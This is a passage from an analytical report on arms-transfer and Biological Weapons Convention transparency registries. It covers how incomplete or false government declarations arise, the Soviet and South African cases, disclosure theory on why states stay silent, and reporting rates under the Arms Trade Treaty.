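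estimate = (aN × bN) / cN = N × (ab / c)

If the two sides report independently, *c* equals *ab* and the estimate is correct. If they tend to hide the same transfers, they also tend to list the same ones, so *c* is larger than *ab* and the estimate is too low.

The error can be large. In a hypothetical set of 200 transfers, half are routine and half are sensitive. Exporters and importers each list 80% of the routine transfers and 20% of the sensitive ones, independently within each group. Each side then lists 100 transfers, and the two lists share 64 routine transfers and 4 sensitive ones, for 68 matches. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147 transfers instead of 200. The two lists together contain 132 different transfers, so a researcher would conclude that about 15 were missing from both. In fact, 68 are missing, 64 of them sensitive.

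Transfers that both sides always hide do not affect the estimate. In the first example, adding 40 such transfers would raise the true total from 100 to 140, but n1, n2 and m would stay the same, so the formula would still give 100.

Innocent mismatches have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Suppose another 10 transfers in the first example were on both lists, but the researcher missed the match because the two governments entered them under different years. Counting them properly raises m from 30 to 40 and lowers the estimate from 100 to 75. The estimated number missing from both lists falls from 20 to 5.

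The same problem would affect an estimate from the 1997 returns. Taken literally, the 42% match rate means that importers listed only 42% of the deliveries they received from governments that also filed, so the true number of deliveries was 2.4 times the number they listed. That is probably too high, because many mismatches had innocent causes. False entries such as Turkmenistan's would raise the estimate further. Shared secrecy would lower it, but not necessarily by the same amount.

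Researchers can match entries generously, counting those from neighbouring years or similar categories as the same transfer, and treat the resulting estimate of missing transfers as a minimum. Generous matching removes most of the error that would make the estimate too high, and any transfers that both governments keep secret would only raise the true number. The estimate still covers only trade between governments that file, so it would miss an American sale to Saudi Arabia if neither government filed. Finding such sales requires a third source, such as SIPRI's database, which draws on published information about arms deals.

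### Weapons that the form leaves out

Comparing the exporter's and importer's returns won't reveal weapons that a buyer assembles under licence. These don't count as international transfers, so both governments can leave them out and still file returns that are complete under the rules. UNIDIR notes that many states are turning to licensed production. The register could therefore record a shrinking share of the weapons that armies acquire, even if its coverage of transfers stays the same.

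Weapons that a country designs and builds for itself are a larger omission, because few governments report them. Of the 43 governments that filed for 2018, nine included purchases from domestic factories. In the returns filed by August 2022, only four did. Even if every government reported these purchases, the figures would be hard to check, because there is no foreign government whose return should show the same sale.

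This makes the register least informative about some of the countries it was meant to cover. Wezeman named China, India, Iran, Israel and South Korea as countries in tense regions that made many or most of their own weapons. India reported every year, but its entries showed only a fraction of what its army was buying because it produced most of its weapons at home.

Some governments consider the register's focus on transfers unfair to importers. Every group of experts that has reviewed the register since 1994 has discussed giving domestic production the same status as imports. None has recommended the change, and the 2022 group only added a sample form for governments that choose to report domestic production.

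The categories also leave out important equipment. The World Peace Foundation points to military electronics and sensors, and to transport and tanker aircraft, which let other forces see or travel further. Ground-to-air missiles are left out too, except portable ones. Governments only have to report the number of items in each category, so "one warship" could be a small landing ship or an aircraft carrier.

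The register also doesn't show how many weapons a country has retired, unless its government volunteers figures on its holdings. In the early 1990s, Greece reported importing 897 tanks and Turkey 966, the largest tank transfers the register had recorded by 2003. Wezeman checked the figures against *The Military Balance*, a reference work on the world's armed forces. Between 1991 and 1996, Turkey's stock grew by 497 tanks, about half the number it had imported, and Greece's fell by 144. Without these stock figures, a reader could have taken the imports for an arms race between two rivals.

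## False and uncheckable declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike arms sales, most activities declared under the BWC involve no second party who could contradict a false entry. More governments now file declarations than ever before, but the governments behind two of the best-documented weapons programmes since the treaty came into force concealed them in their declarations or left them out.

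### Participation: from 19 declarations to 113

Hunger and Isla (2006), in *Confidence-building needs transparency*, found that usually less than a third of members filed declarations in any one year. Filings reached an early peak in 1996, when members expected to agree soon on a way to verify the treaty. According to Shearer and colleagues, 2021 was the first year in which more than half of members filed.

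| Year of filing | Declarations |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 19 |
| 1996 | 53 |
| 2003 | 33 |
| 2005 | 50 |
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, up to 12 September | 108 |

The last figure comes from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East. The treaty then had 189 members, so 57% of them had filed with more than three months of the year left.

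Many declarations arrive late. The unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, gave members the figures in August 2025, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025). Only 67 members met the April deadline that year, although that was up from 39 in 2020. By mid-August, 102 had filed, compared with 88 at the same time in 2024. About 25 of the 113 declarations for 2024 therefore arrived after mid-August.

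The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Feakes attributed much of this drop to training, which donors mostly fund, and warned that the gains could be reversed if the donations stopped. Training helps officials who don't know how to complete the forms, but it doesn't make a government more willing to declare something it wants to hide.

A partial declaration also counts the same as a full one. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a new participant can start with one form and add others in later years. This is a sensible way to bring governments in, but average completeness could fall while participation rises.

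Outsiders can read only a minority of the declarations. Shearer and colleagues found that 31 of the 104 they counted for 2023 were public, or 30%. In August 2025 the public share was 35%, or about 36 declarations, so a researcher without a government password could read that year's declaration from roughly one in five of the 189 members. Hunger and Isla point out that members specified no restriction on access when they adopted the scheme, and that secrecy conflicts with its purpose. At the 2025 talks, some delegations called for more declarations to be made public, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

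### The Soviet Union and Russia

Only eight treaty members filed declarations every year from 1987 to 2005. Hunger and Isla list Russia, which inherited the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, as one of them. During the first five of those years, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them at Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business.

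The Soviet declarations misled mainly by omission. The first forms had no section on military research programmes, so officials could present laboratories as places of permitted research and leave out the weapons work without denying it in writing.

Other governments learned the truth from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that was hard to explain as part of vaccine research, but their hosts continued to deny any weapons work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

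President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in early 1992. On Form F, a new form on past programmes first due that April, Russia declared an offensive programme that had lasted from 1946 until March 1992. This amounted to admitting that Moscow had broken the treaty for all 17 years of its existence. No other entry in the scheme's history is as damaging to the government that made it. But defectors had already revealed the programme and Yeltsin had publicly acknowledged it, so the form did not lead to its discovery.

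American officials judged the 1992 account incomplete and misleading in places, and Russia's next few declarations added little to it. A plan for Russia, Britain and the United States to visit one another's sites broke down within a few years, before any foreign team had entered the Russian military's biological laboratories. Russian officials later retreated from the admission.

At the August 2025 talks, Russia's delegate said the country had taken part every year since 1987 and had volunteered more information than the forms require. The participation claim matches Hunger and Isla's count up to 2005. A reader who judged members by participation would have ranked the Soviet Union among the most reliable.

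### South Africa

South Africa's case is odder, because its government helped expose the programme its declarations leave out. From 1981 to 1995 the country ran a chemical and biological warfare programme called Project Coast, directed largely at the African National Congress and its supporters. Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, trace how the facts emerged. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, held a public hearing on the programme in the late 1990s. More came out at the criminal trial of the programme's former head, and later at a disciplinary hearing before the country's health professions council. In 2002 Gould co-wrote a 300-page report that used public documents to establish that the biological work had been both offensive and defensive.

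By July 2014 South Africa had still not declared an offensive biological programme. The evidence was public, so it could hardly have hoped to keep the programme secret. Rappert and Gould's interviews suggest that some officials did not think the programme belonged on the form. One said that it "wasn't actually an offensive programme" but an effort to find assassination weapons. Another doubted that the state had directed it. A third recalled a debate inside his government about whether an assassination programme counted as offensive.

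The treaty's wording gives little support to this reading. It bans weapons designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and killing political opponents is a hostile purpose whether or not they are foreign. But the interviews show how an official could leave the form unchanged without thinking of it as a lie.

Other governments' silence about South Africa's declaration is harder to excuse. Rappert and Gould went through the records of treaty meetings from 2007 to 2012 and found little, if any, discussion of it. Members had not discussed other governments' declarations about particular past programmes either. Interviewees guessed that 1% to 10% of the officials attending these meetings knew about Project Coast. Some thought this mattered because members who don't know the past can't prevent it from happening again. One thought the subject was over and attention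 had moved to the misuse of new science.

South Africa was active and respected in treaty meetings after apartheid, and other governments seem to have trusted it for that reason rather than because of what it declared in Form F, one of the treaty's confidence-building measures.

### Testing the forms on past programmes

Form F is the easiest part of a declaration to check, because archives open and former officials talk. Nicolas Isla tested it in 2006. As Rappert and Gould summarise the study, it covered Canada, France, Iraq, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Isla graded what each had disclosed about eight aspects of its past programme:

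- administration
- research
- development
- testing
- production
- stockpiling
- military doctrine
- conversion to other uses

A detailed account earned the highest grade, and a bare mention or an account with important gaps earned the middle one. The lowest grade covered both missing information and information that appeared to contradict published sources, so readers can't tell from that grade alone whether an entry was incomplete or inaccurate.

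Isla concluded that governments that have long and actively supported the treaty are not necessarily open about their past. South Africa's case fits this conclusion, which undercuts the habit of assuming that a friendly government's declaration is complete.

According to UNIDIR, about 25 states are believed to have had an offensive programme at some time in the past century. Even a perfect set of declarations on Form F would leave out the programmes that ended with the Second World War, because the form goes back only to 1946.

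### Why a false entry is hard to catch

Checking a declaration about current work is harder, because most of the equipment and skills have peaceful uses. Hunger and Isla name a few activities that can never be peaceful, such as building germ munitions. They consider others borderline, including making a microbe resistant to antibiotics or spreading it as a fine aerosol. Such work is most likely in biodefence programmes, where scientists may create a threat to study defences against it. The number of members declaring these programmes rose from 12 in 1992 to 21 in 2003. Even if a declaration correctly lists a laboratory's staff, floor space and microbes, a reader may not be able to tell what the work is for.

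Those details have also become less informative. Experts told Shearer and colleagues that, with modern methods, research that once required large quantities of dangerous microbes can be done on a small scale. The forms may not capture laboratories below the highest level of containment, where much of this research can take place, so a government could follow the instructions and still omit the laboratories that matter most.

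Ambiguous questions make it hard to tell honest mistakes from concealment. On one form, members report the number of staff at a biodefence facility and then the number of contractors, and they have disagreed about whether the staff number includes contractors. Hunger and Isla also found plain gaps. Spain did not report the funding for its biodefence facilities, and Italy listed vaccine factories without naming the diseases the vaccines protect against.

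Old entries also make the declarations less reliable. By 2005 India had filed only once, in 1997, so readers could not know whether its information was still accurate. If a government files one false form and ticks "nothing new to declare" for the next 20 years, it repeats the falsehood 20 times. Mistakes can persist too, since several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they start each declaration from the previous year's. The officials responsible are often new to the work. In a poll of national contact points at a Geneva workshop in late 2024, 42% had worked on the declarations for only one or two years.

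The treaty's members have not authorised its secretariat to analyse the contents of declarations or question doubtful entries, and they have given it a staff of four.

Switzerland wants the unit's yearly report to cover the content of the declarations as well as their number. The draft recommendations before members in August 2025 would have let the unit compile "factual information" from them. Iran objected that such information should not come from open sources. That restriction would remove most of the benefit, because the unit could only compare declarations with one another. It could notice that a laboratory declared one year was missing the next, but it could not have found Project Coast, because the evidence was in court records and commission hearings.

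Language used to be another obstacle to analyzing the declarations. Since March 2024, an online platform has offered machine translation between the six official UN languages and a searchable archive of more than 2,300 declarations going back to 1987, which makes analysis much easier for any government that wants to do it.

Few members seem to want to read each other's declarations. In the same workshop poll, which about 60 people answered, 29% said they never looked at other members' declarations and 30% said they hardly did. Only 7%, or about four people, read them regularly. Intelligence agencies may read the declarations more closely than the officials who prepare them. People polled at a workshop are not a representative sample, but these are the people who know the forms best, and 77% of those who answered saw value in members discussing the declarations together.

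### Accusations and denials

In practice, challenges to declarations come from rival governments. The US State Department publishes a yearly report on whether other countries are keeping their arms-control promises. In the April 2024 edition, the department assessed that Russia and North Korea both had offensive biological weapons programmes, in violation of the treaty, and raised concerns about China and Iran. It also complained that China, which has filed declarations every year since 1989, has never disclosed in them an offensive programme that American officials believe lasted until at least the late 1980s.

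All four governments reject the accusations. China says it has never had biological weapons. Russia has replied with its own accusations, claiming in 2022 that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories did public health work. Russia called a formal meeting of treaty members, which reached no agreed conclusion. It then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, but only Russia and China voted in favor.

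The evidence for the American findings is mostly classified, so third countries cannot test it. They also cannot settle the question from the declarations, because an innocent government and a guilty one would file much the same document. The Soviet precedent makes the accusation against Russia more believable, especially as outsiders have never been inside the military laboratories, but it does not establish what happens there today.

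The dispute has spread to the forms, on which Russia wants members to declare military biological work they carry out in other countries. Such information could be useful, and a few of the experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed gave the idea some support. Others considered it politically motivated and feared it would make ordinary health cooperation with poorer countries look suspicious. Russia was still pressing for consideration of the proposal in August 2026, according to CBW Events.

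Members have also lost chances to discuss these matters in person. Their annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled for three days but closed on the first, after Russia raised procedural objections, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The United States held a side event that day on its proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty, though many aspects of the plan were unresolved.

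### Is a false declaration better than none?

One defence of the scheme is that even a false declaration is more useful than none, because it commits a government to an account that others can later contradict. A false declaration may also name real sites where investigators could start. Panama's delegate suggested at the 2025 talks that declarations could one day help direct on-site inspections.

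Russia's 1992 form is the best evidence for this view. It remains a written admission by the Russian government that anyone can cite if a later official denies the Soviet programme. But its value comes from the part that was true. The misleading Soviet declarations of the late 1980s played no comparable role in exposing the programme.

Filing a declaration is weak evidence of good behaviour unless cheats are less likely to file than honest members. Suppose that 10 of 100 members have secret weapons programmes, and that 60% of honest members and 60% of cheats file. The filers are then 54 honest members and 6 cheats. Cheats make up 10% of the filers, the same as their share of all members, so a reader learns nothing from who filed. If the risk of exposure kept all but two of the cheats from filing, their share of the filers would fall to 2 in 56, or about 4%, and filing would be mildly reassuring.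 The Soviet Union and South Africa both filed, which suggests that the risk of exposure was too small to deter them.

South Africa is the harder case for the defence, because the contradiction was visible to anyone and members did not use it. A false declaration is useful as a record to contradict only if someone reads it, knows enough to spot the error and is willing to point it out. The outsiders best placed to do this cannot see most declarations, and diplomats have reasons to stay quiet. Rappert and Gould decided against publicly pressing South Africa to correct its form because they thought embarrassing one government might make others more guarded about what they declared or how openly they shared it.

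That worry is reasonable, but if nobody challenges false entries, states can file them without consequence. The defence works best for declarations that are public and specific enough to be wrong. If a declaration names a laboratory, states its budget and lists microbes, a former employee or a journalist can dispute those details. They can dispute almost nothing in a restricted form with "nothing new to declare" ticked, though it still counts towards the year's total.

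## Why governments report too little or not at all

Little more than a third of UN members file reports on arms transfers or military spending, and just over half of BWC members file declarations. A well-known economic theory implies that nearly every government would report if readers suspected the worst of those that didn't. The theory is still a good place to start, because it rests on a few assumptions and the UN registries show which of them fail.

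### Why silence should be rare

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, analysed sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it. Buyers who see no proof assume the product is poor, so sellers of good products disclose. The remaining sellers' products are then worse on average, which gives the best of those sellers a reason to disclose too.

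The same reasoning works for governments. Suppose their conduct is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), that a report reveals it truthfully, and that every government wants readers to rate it as highly as possible. If nobody reports, readers can only assume the average, 0.5, so every government above 0.5 gains by reporting. Once those governments report, the average of the silent ones falls to 0.25, so governments above 0.25 report as well. The average then falls to 0.125, and this continues until only a government at exactly 0 has nothing to gain by reporting.

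Now suppose that preparing a report costs 0.1 on the same scale. If all governments below some threshold *t* stay silent, readers rate them at their average, *t*/2. A government exactly at the threshold gets *t* − 0.1 by reporting and *t*/2 by staying silent. It has no preference when the two are equal:

t − 0.1 = t/2, so t = 0.2

The fifth of governments that fall below 0.2 don't report. A modest burden therefore keeps some governments from reporting, but far fewer than in the UN registries, and they are still the worst ones.

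The theory needs four things to be true:

- Readers can check the claims.
- Reporting is cheap.
- Readers know that the reporter has the facts.
- Readers notice who is silent and think less of them.

### Where the assumptions fail

Readers can check some reported arms transfers against the other country's report, but they can check very little in a declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention. If nobody can check a report, a government with a bad record can claim a good one. An honest report then does little for a government's reputation, and governments that don't report look hardly worse than those that do.

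Filing has become easier, with little visible effect on how many governments report. In 2012 the UN introduced an online tool for the arms register, and 20% of the governments that filed that year used it. The share was 85% in United Nations (2018) and more than 99% in United Nations (2020). Yet governments had submitted 31 returns by July 2020, down from 36 by July 2018. The pandemic may explain part of that fall. But an online form shortens only the last step of reporting, after officials have collected the figures.

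Governments in the Americas stopped reporting to the Organization of American States even though it took almost no work. The organization asks its members to send it a copy of the return they have already prepared for the UN register. According to Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar (2020), in *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls*, eight governments did so for 2010, four for 2011, two for 2012 and none after that. Several governments in the region were still filing with the UN. They may have seen no point in forwarding a document that was already online, which suggests that governments will skip even a small reporting task when it brings no benefit.

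Readers also can't assume that a silent government has the facts. UNIDIR notes that many governments have weak procedures for collecting data on arms transfers, or none at all. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) how much this matters. Suppose that reporting is free again, but a quarter of governments, good and bad alike, have no data. The silent group now contains those governments, whose average is 0.5, and the governments below *t* that do have data, whose average is *t*/2. The threshold is where a government with data would get the same rating either way:

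(0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75t × t/2) / (0.25 + 0.75t) = t, so t = 1/3

Half of all governments now report nothing. Half of those have no data, and the other half use the first group's silence to hide their poor conduct. Helping governments collect data would therefore produce more reports and make it harder for the others to hide.

The last assumption, that readers notice silence, may be the weakest. If only a share *p* of readers pay attention, a report brings that share of the benefit, and with a cost of 0.1 the threshold rises to 0.2/*p*. If half of readers pay attention, governments below 0.4 stay silent. If a fifth do, the threshold reaches 1 and no government gains by reporting. In the poll of BWC officials in Geneva, only 7% said they regularly read other members' declarations.

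Governments can publicly support a registry without reporting to it. United Nations (2016), a review of the arms register by government experts from 15 states, compared governments' votes with their reports. In the General Assembly, 163 governments voted for the register in 2011 or 2013, and none voted against it. Of those 163, 69 filed nothing from 2011 to 2015. All but eight of the 69 had filed at some time before 2011, so most of them knew how. They seem to have faced no consequences for stopping.

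### The Johns Hopkins interviews

The most detailed evidence on governments' own reasons comes from the Johns Hopkins study of BWC declarations. Shearer and colleagues invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries and held 37 interviews with 53 experts from 24 countries, 23 with members of national delegations and 14 with independent experts. The interviewers followed a common guide but let people spend more time on what mattered to them, and promised not to attribute remarks. Four researchers then tagged the transcripts and notes with 73 codes for topics and attitudes. They gave priority to codes that appeared in at least ten interviews or that differed clearly in frequency between delegations and independent experts.

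Apart from the dispute over whether filing is a duty, the main barrier was that filing took too much work for what it achieved. An official has to work out which laboratories and programmes count, then find the right people in ministries, universities and companies. The first declaration takes far more work than later ones. In countries with small disarmament teams, the same few people also prepare reports for other bodies, such as the World Health Organization. Interviewees described a vicious circle in which few members file and hardly anyone analyses the declarations, so officials see little reason to spend time on them.

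Some delegations said filing helped them at home, because collecting the data put them in touch with their own laboratories and exposed gaps in national laws. Officials from poorer countries also saw declarations as a way to find partners who could offer assistance. These benefits don't depend on anyone else reading the forms, which may be why participation can grow even though few people read them.

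The study's main weakness is who took part. Seventeen of the 23 delegation interviews were with members that file regularly, three were with new filers, and only two were with members that had filed rarely or never, although nearly half of all members don't file regularly. The results therefore show mostly what filers believe about non-filers. Eleven member states declined to take part, and a government that was hiding something would probably blame its workload anyway. The counts also measure how often a topic came up, not how many governments a barrier stopped. Shearer and colleagues warn against generalizing them to all members.

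### The 2016 questionnaire

For the arms register, the 2016 expert group tried to ask governments directly. It considered four possible reasons for the decline:

- The information might not be relevant to every region's security.
- Small arms were missing from the main categories.
- The register asks more of importers than of countries that make their own weapons.
- Some governments had technical and bureaucratic problems.

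Secrecy is not on the list, although elsewhere in the report the group acknowledged that security concerns sometimes lead governments to file incomplete returns.

The group could not say which reasons mattered most, so it drafted a questionnaire for UNODA to send to all UN member states. The questions covered whether a government had a procedure for compiling its return, had enough resources, faced technical difficulties and knew about the online form. They also covered whether the government found the register relevant and intended to file that year and, if not, why.

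Seven governments replied in 2017 and three more in 2018, including the Dominican Republic and Madagascar, neither of which was among the 36 governments that had filed by that July. By July 2020 the total was 17, or 9% of UN members. The group needed answers from governments that hadn't filed, but 17 replies are far too few to explain why well over 100 governments file nothing. The wording was also a problem, because the form gives officials an easy answer with its box for "insufficient resources" but has no box for secrecy.

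### Who reports and who stopped

Governments won't explain why they don't report, so researchers have looked for patterns in who files. James Lebovic, in *Democracies and Transparency* (2006), analysed returns to the arms register for 1992–2001 and found that democracies were more likely to report. This fits the idea that governments used to scrutiny at home are more willing to report internationally. But most of Europe's democracies are also rich and belong to the OSCE, whose members have committed to exchange arms data with one another, so they may file because they already have the data.

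Democracy also can't explain the later decline. According to Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, the share of European governments with a return online fell from 87% for 2013 to 51% for 2018, although most of the continent remained democratic. The share also fell among high-income countries worldwide, from 69% to 38% (40 governments to 22), though these countries still had officials who could fill in the form. Some returns were missing from the UN website, so the true fall was probably smaller. SIPRI's other count for 2018 has 43 governments in total, seven more than Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found. Even if all seven were rich, the high-income share would still have fallen to 50%.

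Lack of staff is a better explanation for low-income countries, where the share never rose above 10% in those years and was zero in three of them. But more of these countries reported on their laws and controls under a UN programme against the illegal trade in small arms, with the share rising from 30% in 2014 to 53% in 2018. The 2016 group thought that small arms were a more pressing threat in Africa and Latin America than tanks and warships, so relevance may explain part of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, because the UN has asked governments to include small arms transfers in the arms register since 2017 and low-income countries did not return.

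UNODA's *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023), a guide for national officials, counts 178 UN members, nearly all of them, that have filed with the arms register at least once. Governments find it harder to keep filing every year, when staff change and nobody asks about a missing report.

The fall in nil reports is the best clue to the early decline. In 2007, 53% of returns were nil reports, and in 2015 only 26% were. Converted into numbers of governments, these percentages give:

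| Year of filing | Nil reports | Other returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 60 | 53 | 113 |
| 2015 | 14 | 40 | 54 |

Nil reports account for 46 of the 59 lost returns, or 78%. These governments probably stopped filing because it brought them no benefit. Secrecy and heavy paperwork are unlikely to be the main reasons, since a government with no transfers to declare has little to hide and very little data to collect.

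Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that since the mid-2010s, returns from larger exporters and importers had increasingly been missing too, including those of China and the United States for 2018, though they could not rule out that the website was incomplete.

### Secrecy and the fear of attack

Secrecy matters more in some regions than in others. Wezeman (2019) found in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* that participation was particularly low in regions with international tensions and conflict. In the Middle East, only Lebanon and Qatar filed reports between 2012 and 2015.

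*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why even a government that keeps its promises may prefer secrecy. An arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same information can help a rival plan an attack. If no level of monitoring is both revealing enough and safe enough, the two sides will arm themselves instead of agreeing. The paper's cases include Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War and the Cold War military rivalry.

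This argument undermines the basis for applying disclosure theory to registries. In Grossman's and Milgrom's analysis, a good seller never loses by telling the truth. A peaceful government with a weak army might lose by reporting truthfully, because its neighbours would learn that it is an easy target. Readers of the registry could then infer nothing about its conduct from its silence.

But Coe and Vaynman write about monitoring close enough to verify an agreement, and the UN registries reveal much less. A rival with satellites and spies is unlikely to learn anything new from a yearly count of imported tanks that isn't due until five months after the year ends. Disclosing a full list of the weapons a country holds is more dangerous. Even so, 25 of the 54 governments that filed in 2015 volunteered data on their holdings. Many of them probably had little to fear from their neighbours, so this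 doesn't show that the same disclosure would be safe for Israel or Pakistan.

A government that wants secrecy can also report without disclosing everything to the public. It can leave out sensitive items, or choose a scheme that allows restricted reports. According to UNIDIR, 22 of the 63 Arms Trade Treaty members that had reported on their 2021 transfers by late August 2022 kept their reports from the public. Secrecy may therefore reduce completeness and public access more than it reduces participation.

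### Fatigue, unfairness and imitation

Governments now have several similar reports to prepare. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar compared three schemes for reporting arms transfers: the UN register, the Arms Trade Treaty and an OSCE exchange. Participation in each fell, but the number of governments that reported to at least one stayed at 74 or 75 for 2016, 2017 and 2018. This looks more like reporting fatigue than a general move towards secrecy, since governments were still willing to report somewhere. The recent recovery of the UN register, helped by the box that lets UNODA reuse treaty reports, also suggests fatigue.

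Fatigue explains the earlier decline less well, because participation in the UN register had already fallen to 52 governments in 2012, and the first treaty reports weren't due until May 2016.

The figures partly support the complaint about unfairness. An average of 31 governments a year reported exports in 2012–15, about the same as in the previous four years, while the average number reporting imports fell from 42 to 27. That is what one would expect if importers resented having to reveal more than countries that build their own weapons. However, the rule has been the same since 1992, and participation rose under it before falling. UNIDIR doubts that giving domestic production equal status would remove the main obstacles to participation.

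Governments may decide to stop filing when they see their neighbours stop without consequences. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the number of filers dropped from 16 in 2011 to 6 in 2012, which could be due to imitation or to something that affected the whole region at once. To demonstrate imitation, a researcher would have to show that governments tend to stop after their neighbours do, not at the same time.

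### One registry grew while the other shrank

The number of BWC declarations more than doubled between 2005 and 2024. Returns to the arms register fell from 113 to 52 between 2007 and 2012 and have only partly recovered. These different trends are hard to explain by causes that should have reduced reporting to both registries, such as reporting fatigue or growing distrust between the major powers. BWC declarations kept rising after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when that distrust was at its worst in decades.

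Restricted reports don't seem to explain the difference, even though the BWC allows them and the arms register doesn't. BWC members had that option in the years when few of them filed, and reporting rates fell under the Arms Trade Treaty, which also allows it.

Practical help fits both trends better. BWC members have received donor-funded training and regular reminders. The arms register had its own campaign earlier, when the UN held ten regional workshops, five of them in Africa, between 2001 and 2006 and in 2009. Participation was highest for 2001–2006, when between 113 and 124 governments filed for each year. The number of African filers peaked at 17 in 2001 and 2003 and was zero in 2015.

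The timing doesn't prove that the workshops increased reporting. The number of filers in Latin America and the Caribbean peaked at 26 in 2002, although the Americas had only one workshop in the whole period. Still, training and reminders can explain why more governments file with a registry that has few readers, and why those with nothing to declare gradually stop filing when the training and reminders end.

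### Ranking the causes

How much each cause matters depends on whether one counts governments that don't report or activity that goes unreported. The ratings below are a judgement based on the evidence above, because no study has measured all the causes together.

| Cause | Effect on participation | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Little benefit from filing and no penalty for silence | Large | Moderate |
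| Lack of staff and data | Large in poorer countries | Small |
| Reporting fatigue | Moderate | Small |
| Secrecy and fear of attack | Moderate, mostly in tense regions | Large |
| Political decisions to stop | Small | Large |
| Unfairness to importers | Small | Small |
| Imitation | Unknown | Unknown |

The table lists political decisions separately because China's years of absence from the arms register and the American withdrawal in 2026 had little to do with workload or military secrets, and training would not have prevented either. Training can bring back many small countries that have little to report, but a registry that relied on it could approach full participation while still missing most of the world's weapons and military spending.

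## Whether a legal duty or an outside check improves reports

A treaty can oblige governments to report, or outsiders can check what they write. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) requires its members to report much the same transfers that governments report voluntarily to the UN arms register. Countries grade their own readiness for disease outbreaks every year for the World Health Organization (WHO), and since 2016 outside experts have also graded the countries that invite them, so the two sets of grades can be compared.

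### Reporting rates under the Arms Trade Treaty

The treaty entered into force in December 2014 and had 118 members in August 2026. Each must report its arms exports and imports by 31 May every year, starting soon after it joins. The treaty has no penalty for failing to file, so its record can't show how well a duty backed by fines would work.

The table gives the counts that Nijs presented in August 2026. The conference figures come from the treaty's yearly meeting, usually held about three months after the deadline. The percentage for restricted reports is a share of the reports filed, and the other percentages are shares of the reports due.

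| Year of the transfers | Reports due | Filed on time | Filed by that year's conference | Filed by August 2026 | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 49% | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2016 | 75 | 41% | 63% | 79% | 12% |
| 2017 | 89 | 42% | 54% | 75% | 15% |
| 2018 | 92 | 50% | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| 2019 | 97 | 38% | no figure | 77% | 29% |
| 2020 | 105 | 44% | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 44% | 57% | 73% | 34% |
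| 2022 | 110 | 35% | 58% | 73% | 33% |
| 2023 | 112 | 46% | 57% | 72% | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | 44% | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 41% | 61% | 61% | 30% |

Members file many of their reports late, some of them by years. For 2021, the reporting rate was 44% at the deadline and 57% at the conference. It had reached 62% by early 2023 and 72% by March 2026, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), prepared for the treaty's twelfth conference.

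The fall from 87% for 2015 to 61% for 2025 is misleading because members have had ten more years to file the 2015 reports. The rate at the conference stage fell from 72% to 54% within two years and has since stayed between 54% and 64%.

In March 2026, 63% of members had filed every report they owed, up from 59% the previous August. Both figures include late reports. Stohl and Bramlett found that 23 members, or 20% of those due to report, had never filed a report as of October 2025. Seventeen of the 23 were least developed countries or small island states, which suggests that many lacked the staff or data to report, and a legal duty doesn't provide either. The Bahamas and Guyana, which had owed reports since 2016, filed their first in 2025.

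### Would treaty members have reported anyway?

For 2022, members have filed 80 treaty reports, and governments have filed 79 returns with the voluntary register. Those totals represent 73% of the governments asked to report under the treaty and 41% of those asked by the register. But governments choose whether to join a treaty, and those willing to report are more likely to join.

Treaty members are much more likely than non-members to report to the voluntary register. Stohl and Bramlett's lists imply that 62 of the 114 UN member states in the treaty had filed with the register for 2024 (54%), compared with 6 of the 79 outside it (8%). Some of the 62 returns were treaty reports that UNODA reused, which treaty members allowed for 41 of their 2024 reports. Excluding all 41 would leave 21 returns, a rate of 18%, which is still more than double that of non-members.

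Early members also report more than later ones. Of the 61 governments that already had to report for 2015, 83% had filed their 2024 reports by March 2026, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting. The rate for all members was 68%, which implies a rate of only about 50% for those that joined later. If every country joined the treaty, the reporting rate would probably fall further.

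A fairer test is to compare the two schemes before UNODA began reusing treaty reports. Members had filed about 55 treaty reports for 2018 by the August 2019 conference. SIPRI researchers counted only 43 register returns for the same year, some of them from governments outside the treaty, such as Russia. At least a dozen governments therefore reported under the treaty but not to the register. The legal duty may not explain this difference, because the treaty also lets members keep their reports from the public. About 16 of the treaty reports now on file for 2018 are restricted, and some of those governments might have filed nothing if they had been required to publish.

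### What a compliant report can leave out

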